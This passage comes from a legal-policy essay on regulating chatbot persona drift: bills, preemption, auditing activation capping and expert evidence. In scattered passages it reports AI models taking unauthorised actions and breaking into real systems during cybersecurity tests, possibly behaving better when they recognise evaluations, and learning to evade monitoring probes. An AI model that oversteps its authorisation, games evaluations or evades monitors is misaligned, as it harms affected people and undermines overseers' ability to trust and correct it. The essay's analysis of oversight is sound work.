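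The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. A plaintiff could then cite a persona method as a possible safer design. The GUARD Act, another Senate bill, would ban AI companions for minors, so it doesn't address how to design one safely for them. Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January.

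Supporters of a federal duty argue that voluntary protections are too easy to withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children. It proposes that developers and deployers take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm and publish the results of safety tests on minors. It cites an October rating in which Common Sense Media, a children's media group, found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

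*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill with no legal force until a legislature adopts it. It covers all chatbots, not just companions. Its supporters compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. Dozens of organisations have endorsed the bill, including National Nurses United and Oxfam America.

The model bill would require providers to assess their chatbots for emotional dependence, compulsive use and severe harms such as suicide attempts, using measures set by the attorney general. It would also require them to disable, for minors, any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these outcomes. Persona stabilization could help a provider keep a feature such as long-term memory if tests showed that stabilization reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

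The bill would also make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care". This is stricter than ordinary product liability, because the plaintiff would not have to prove a defect. Persona stabilization could reduce injuries, and so the damages the provider owes, but using it would not be a defence. The bill would therefore give developers a strong incentive to find methods that work, but it would make the legal standard of care almost irrelevant.

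Opponents can fairly reply that such a rule would punish careful developers along with careless ones, and that a small company might withdraw a useful chatbot it could not insure. The plaintiff would also still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is the hardest question. A duty to test for unreasonable risks and act on the results seems better. It avoids writing one technology into statute, which Dickinson warned against, and it would produce the evidence about distressed users that courts now lack. Critics may still object to this duty on First Amendment grounds.

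The model bill restricts training on users' conversations, and bars it for minors, but its definition of training excludes changes made to address identified risks. This exclusion would help researchers, because a provider could use real conversations to correct drift more easily than to improve its product in general. The rules on parental consent would still apply to younger users.

### Federal override of state law

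Congress could displace all these state laws, but no federal statute doing so was in force as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous ones. The order does not have the force of an act of Congress, so the state statutes stand unless a court strikes them down. It also asked the administration to propose that Congress override state AI laws, but exempted child-safety laws from that proposal. Levy reported in October 2026 that Trump had continued to warn states against regulating AI and that states had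 continued to do so.

If Congress acts, the wording will decide whether injured users can still sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 car claimed that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court barred her claim because it conflicted with federal rules that deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the family of a woman killed by a boat propeller claimed that the motor should have had a guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it, but the Court let the suit proceed because that decision did not forbid states to require them.

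A federal law that deliberately let developers choose among several persona methods could therefore bar a claim that a developer should have used activation capping, just as the federal rule that gave carmakers a choice of restraints barred the airbag claim against Honda. If Congress simply declined to require any method, such a claim could survive, as the propeller guard claim did. Congress could also override the state statutes but expressly preserve negligence and product liability claims, which would leave juries to decide what reasonable care requires.

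## Could a court or regulator verify that a persona is stabilized?

From July 2027, California will require independent auditors to check whether chatbot operators comply with Adam's Law. An operator may say it uses activation capping, which stops a model's activations from falling below a chosen limit along the Assistant Axis. An auditor with enough access could confirm that the cap is running, but would find it much harder to confirm that it protects anyone.

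### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a company called Larkspur sells an assistant built on its own 64-layer model. Larkspur tells a regulator that it caps layers 46 to 53 at the 25th percentile, as Lu and colleagues did with Qwen. The regulator's auditor must establish that the cap runs in the model customers use, that it uses the stated layers and limit, that the axis still tracks the persona after each update, and that harmful replies become rarer in realistic long conversations.

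Her findings will depend on her access. With outputs only, she can talk to the chatbot as a customer would. With logs, she can read the records Larkspur keeps, such as settings, transcripts and counts of how often the cap acted. Access to activations lets her read the model's internal numbers as it runs. With the weights, she can run her own copy and switch the cap on and off.

| What she must establish | Outputs only | Logs | Activations | Weights |
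|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap runs for customers | Weak hints | Settings and dates, if the records are complete | Direct evidence, if they come from the live service | Nothing about the live service |
| The layers and limit | Nothing | The stated settings | The actual settings | The effect of any setting she tries |
| The axis still tracks the persona | Nothing | Larkspur's own tests | Her own test, if she chooses the prompts | Her own test |
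| Harmful replies fall | The rate with the cap on | Real conversations, subject to privacy | Whether the cap acted in a given conversation | A comparison with the cap off |

### Is the cap running?

An auditor can't verify that a persona is stabilized just by talking to the model, because its wording is partly random and the cap leaves many replies unchanged. The auditor will probably start with Larkspur's settings file. But the file only records what the engineers intended, and some conversations may reach the model by a route that bypasses the cap.

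Anthropic had a similar gap in a different safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. An auditor who tested only an ordinary customer account could have seen the filters working and missed the gap. Larkspur's auditor should therefore ask for a list of every route to the model, including voice and business services, and sample each one.

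Cryptography may eventually offer a stronger check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and later proves, without revealing the weights, that this model produced a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at about 72 times the computing needed for normal running, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would be impractical for Larkspur, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to its computing. The auditor would have to choose the replies after Larkspur had sent them, because otherwise the company could switch the cap on just for the sample.

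The proof would also have to include the cap, because a proof about the weights alone does not show that Larkspur adjusted the activations. Adding the cap looks feasible because it is simple arithmetic, but the team tested its prototype on an ordinary Llama model. The team also warns that its paper, formally verified protocol and working code may not match exactly.

### Are the layers and limit what the company says?

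With access to activations, the auditor can compare the projection onto the axis before and after the cap acts. If h′ stands for the capped activations, the capping rule gives

⟨h′,v⟩ = max(⟨h,v⟩, τ)

After capping, the projection is the larger of the original projection and the limit. A graph of the capped values therefore can never fall below the limit, even while the chatbot is encouraging a user to kill himself. Larkspur could show the regulator such a graph in good faith, but it would prove only that the cap was calculated correctly.

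The values before capping and a count of how often the cap acts are more useful. If the cap changes one reply in 5,000, Larkspur has probably set the limit too low to matter. But a high count doesn't show that the limit is right. Lu and colleagues found their limit by trial and error on other models.

### Does the axis still work after an update?

Larkspur retrains its model in March and keeps the old axis. The auditor can recompute the axis on the new model and compare the two directions. This need not take much work, since Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the published axis with only a small set of prompts, but she would have to repeat the test in other languages.

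Even if the directions match almost perfectly, the limit may be out of date. If the update raised every projection by two points, a limit that used to affect a quarter of the samples might now affect almost none. And if the update made Larkspur's default assistant more flattering, the new axis measures closeness to that more flattering assistant.

The model's behaviour can also change while its projection onto the axis stays the same. In the earlier two-number example, v is (0.6, 0.8). Before the update, a conversation produces activations of (3, 2), with a projection of 3.4. Afterwards, the same conversation produces (5, 0.5), and the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is again 3.4. The activations have moved 2.5 units at right angles to the axis. If that direction corresponds to flattery, the chatbot has become more flattering even though its projection hasn't changed.

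Training can cause this by accident. If Larkspur's engineers reward the model for a high projection, it may learn to produce one without behaving any better. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists "probes a model learns to slip" among the field's measurement problems. The auditor should ask whether Larkspur used the axis in training. She should also compare the axis readings with people's scores of the model's replies.

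### Do harmful replies become rarer?

To measure the cap's effect, the auditor needs to run the same tests with it on and off, which requires the weights or Larkspur's help. She also needs a large sample. Suppose 10% of long conversations contain a harmful reply without the cap and 4% do with it. If she tests 100 conversations each way, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 13 percentage points, so she can't rule out that the cap does nothing. With 1,000 each way, the interval narrows to roughly 4 to 8 points.

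An assistant could pass a test perfectly and still harm many people. If a test of 1,000 conversations turns up no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 3,600 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT each week would receive a harmful reply.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts quickly, so the auditor will probably have a language model score them. Suppose this judge catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10 conversations in 1,000 are harmful, it flags about 59, and 50 of those are false alarms. If the cap then halves the number of harmful conversations to five, the judge still flags about 54, a drop of only 7%. The judge might also give capped replies better scores for their more reserved tone, whether or not they are safer. Clinicians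 should therefore read the flagged conversations and a sample of the others, though the poor agreement among DistressBench's raters suggests that they will need a detailed scoring guide.

Simulated users may be more compliant than real ones, because developers usually train language models to be agreeable. A model playing a lonely man, for example, may accept advice to phone his sister when the real man would ignore it. The auditor could instead replay real transcripts, with suitable privacy protections, but these stop being realistic soon after the assistant's replies differ from the recorded ones.

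The model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity exercise. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. If two expert bodies can't agree on the cause, an auditor should hesitate to attribute a good score to Larkspur's cap.

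An evaluator can make the tests look more like ordinary use and check the results against live conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk. These reviews show how much an outsider's findings depend on access, though they don't concern chatbot personas.

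Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

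A reviewer who sees only documents can test the reasoning and find weaknesses that the public can't see, but she can't confirm that the monitoring ran as described or that the company's tests would have revealed a greater risk. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A similar review of Larkspur could reveal that its evidence came from jailbreaks instead of distressed users, but it would miss a cap that was off for some customers.

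Asking the company questions helps reviewers check its claims. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw an unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The team's first results appeared in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

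METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, so the public could check less of this work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. That may satisfy a regulator that can see the evidence itself, but it would not satisfy a court, where the other side must be able to challenge an expert's reasons.

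An outside review can also expose gaps in a company's own searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found them while preparing material for METR. An auditor who relied on that first search could have missed the incident too.

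METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. She is writing about loss of control over AI, but her point applies to Larkspur. An auditor can check the claim "we cap layers 46 to 53", but can't check "our persona is stable" until somebody defines the test.

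### Three ways to write the rule

A legislature could require a technique, a result or a process. A technique rule might read: "A developer shall apply activation capping along the Assistant Axis in every chatbot it offers to the public." An auditor could check this with the first two steps of the Larkspur audit. The rule would probably fail by allowing a cap with such a low limit that it almost never acts. It would also penalise a developer that got better results from training alone. Writing the published settings into the rule would not help, because a 40-layer model has no layer 46.

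A result rule could turn the test suggested for an OpenAI settlement into a general duty: "In 1,000 long test conversations with simulated vulnerable users, no more than 1% may contain a harmful reply." Developers would likely train for the test or keep retaking it. A model that gives a harmful reply in 1.5% of such conversations would still pass about 12% of the time by luck. If Larkspur could submit five slightly different versions of equal quality, at least one would pass about 47% of the time. The rule would have to require that every attempt be counted and that the test conversations stay secret.

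A process rule might read: "A developer shall maintain a written plan for reducing persona drift, test each release, record the results and correct serious failures." This suits a young technology because the developer can change its methods as research improves. If the rule fails, it will probably be because developers comply by documenting many weak tests. "Serious failures" is also vague enough that a developer could raise the objection that defeated the order in *LabMD*, and a rule that only required reporting could produce figures as hard to interpret as the referral counts under SB 243.

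The best rule for now would combine the last two. It would specify a test and require the developer to publish every result, keep the tested model and explain what it did about any failures, but not yet set a pass mark. Regulators don't know what failure rate is achievable, so an arbitrary limit such as 1% could excuse a careless developer or keep a useful product off the market.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

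*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that courts should look at a system's design features instead of trying to judge its outputs. Its Reasonable Agent Standard is meant for AI agents, which can plan and act over many steps, but Yao also applies it to a companion chatbot in a scenario based on *Garcia*.

The standard draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Partners in a shared activity fit their plans to each other's, respond to each other and know what they are jointly trying to do. Yao claims only that AI systems imitate this well enough for users to rely on them. Under the standard, a developer takes reasonable care if its system's design enforces the norms that real partners follow.

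That leads to four duties. The system must get confirmation before a high-risk action, such as committing a user to a large payment. It must show its sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice. During long or sensitive interactions, it must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals, a check Yao calls runtime grounding. The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs.

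In the *Garcia* scenario, the chatbot's goals shift until it encourages self-harm, though the user never asked for that. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a legal term for abandoning the employer's business for one's own. An employer is generally not liable for an employee's frolic. On this view, the user isn't responsible for the chatbot's frolic either, but the developer is strictly liable because it built a system that could depart from the shared plan without any grounding check.

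Yao argues that most judges and jurors lack the expertise to evaluate a model's outputs, whereas the presence of a feature is "a question of system design, not statistical inference". An auditor can inspect the code, the interface and the logs. This is a real advantage for confirmation gates, because whether the agent asked before spending money is a yes-or-no question.

The argument is much weaker for persona drift. Larkspur's cap is an identifiable feature, and the auditor could confirm that it exists without learning whether it helps anyone. Jurors may also find the outputs easier to judge than the design. They can see what is wrong with a chatbot telling a delusional man he is sane without training in machine learning, but they would need an expert to explain why a limit of 3 was too low.

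Runtime grounding is particularly weak with vulnerable users, because a check against the user's own goals fails when those goals have become part of the illness. If ChatGPT had asked Allan Brooks whether he still wanted to develop his theory, he would probably have said yes. Yao's standard also permits checks by an external evaluator and thresholds for interrupting a conversation. These suit such cases better, but somebody would have to measure how well they work, which would require the statistics the standard was meant to avoid. Yao accepts that the standard needs testing, and that users may click through confirmations or find ways around the checks.

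Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a related proposal in *Operational Agency*. After a harm, courts would consider a system's safety architecture as evidence, using it as a proxy for the standard of care, and would trace responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This avoids fixing a list of required features in advance. A missing cap would be one fact about the company's choices, and the court would still need expert help to decide how much it mattered.

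### Getting the evidence before a jury

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) is the leading federal case on whether jurors may hear an expert's opinion. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Under the current federal rule, the party offering the expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable.

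An expert on capping would do well on some of these points, because anyone with an open model can test the method and a leading conference accepted the paper. But nobody knows the error rate with distressed users, and there is no accepted standard for choosing the layers or the limit. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. A judge might well exclude an expert who used jailbreak results from Qwen to draw conclusions about a death involving GPT-4o. Exclusion would be much less likely if the expert had run the cap on GPT-4o with the actual conversation.

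California's leading decision on expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed that a failed clinical trial had cost it between about $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits, relying on an expert who compared it with the industry's largest firms. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony as speculative. It held that judges must check whether an expert's material and reasoning support the conclusion, but must not choose between competing opinions.

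Under *Sargon*, the 60% figure from the jailbreak tests should not be enough to support a claim about suicidal users. The expert's results from replaying the plaintiff's own conversation should have a better chance. OpenAI could also invoke *People v. Kelly* (1976), a voiceprint identification case that requires a new scientific technique to have gained general acceptance. Taking readings on the Assistant Axis might count as such a technique. The plaintiff could avoid some of that dispute by relying on the changed replies instead of the readings.

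Yao argues that research on models' internals isn't yet reliable enough to use as evidence at trial. That is right when an expert uses a reading of those internals to explain why the model wrote something, but it is too strict when the expert only switches a cap on and reports how the replies changed.

### What activation records could prove in one case

A plaintiff could ask for activation records during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The company may not have kept any, because they take up so much storage. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per word fragment across the outputs of its 80 layers, so a conversation of a million fragments would fill 1.3 terabytes. Recording only the projection at each layer would take about 160 megabytes for the same conversation.

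An expert can usually recompute the activations, which helps plaintiffs, but this requires the exact version of the model, the full conversation, and any hidden instructions or memories that the company added. Small differences in software can alter the numbers slightly. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask the company early to preserve the model, because an expert can't accurately recompute the activations from a transcript without it.

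The company will object that its weights are trade secrets. In 1992, a California appeals court let Bridgestone withhold its rubber formulas from people suing over a tyre failure, because they had not shown that they needed the formulas to prove their case. A chatbot plaintiff can make a stronger argument for access, since testing the model is the only way to find out how it would have behaved with a cap. The court could have the expert work on the company's computers under a confidentiality order, without taking a copy of the weights.

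If Larkspur were sued over a suicide, the records could show when the model moved away from the Assistant persona and whether the cap took effect. If Larkspur's own monitoring had registered low readings for weeks, that would help prove the company knew or should have known of the danger. If the cap took effect on the worst reply and the reply was still harmful, Larkspur could argue that capping was no solution, while the family could argue that the company had set the cap badly.

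The expert could then replay the message that preceded the worst reply 100 times with the cap and 100 times without it. If 70 replies were harmful without the cap and 20 with it, a jury could reasonably conclude that a working cap would probably have changed that reply. The replay would understate the cap's effect if the cap would have kept the conversation from reaching that point, but the expert can't reconstruct those earlier weeks with any confidence.

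Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference when the company's logs are missing or inadequate. But under federal law, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, and a company that never recorded its projections has not lost any records. The family could still argue that failing to keep such records was careless in itself, and a statute requiring the logs would make that argument much easier to win.
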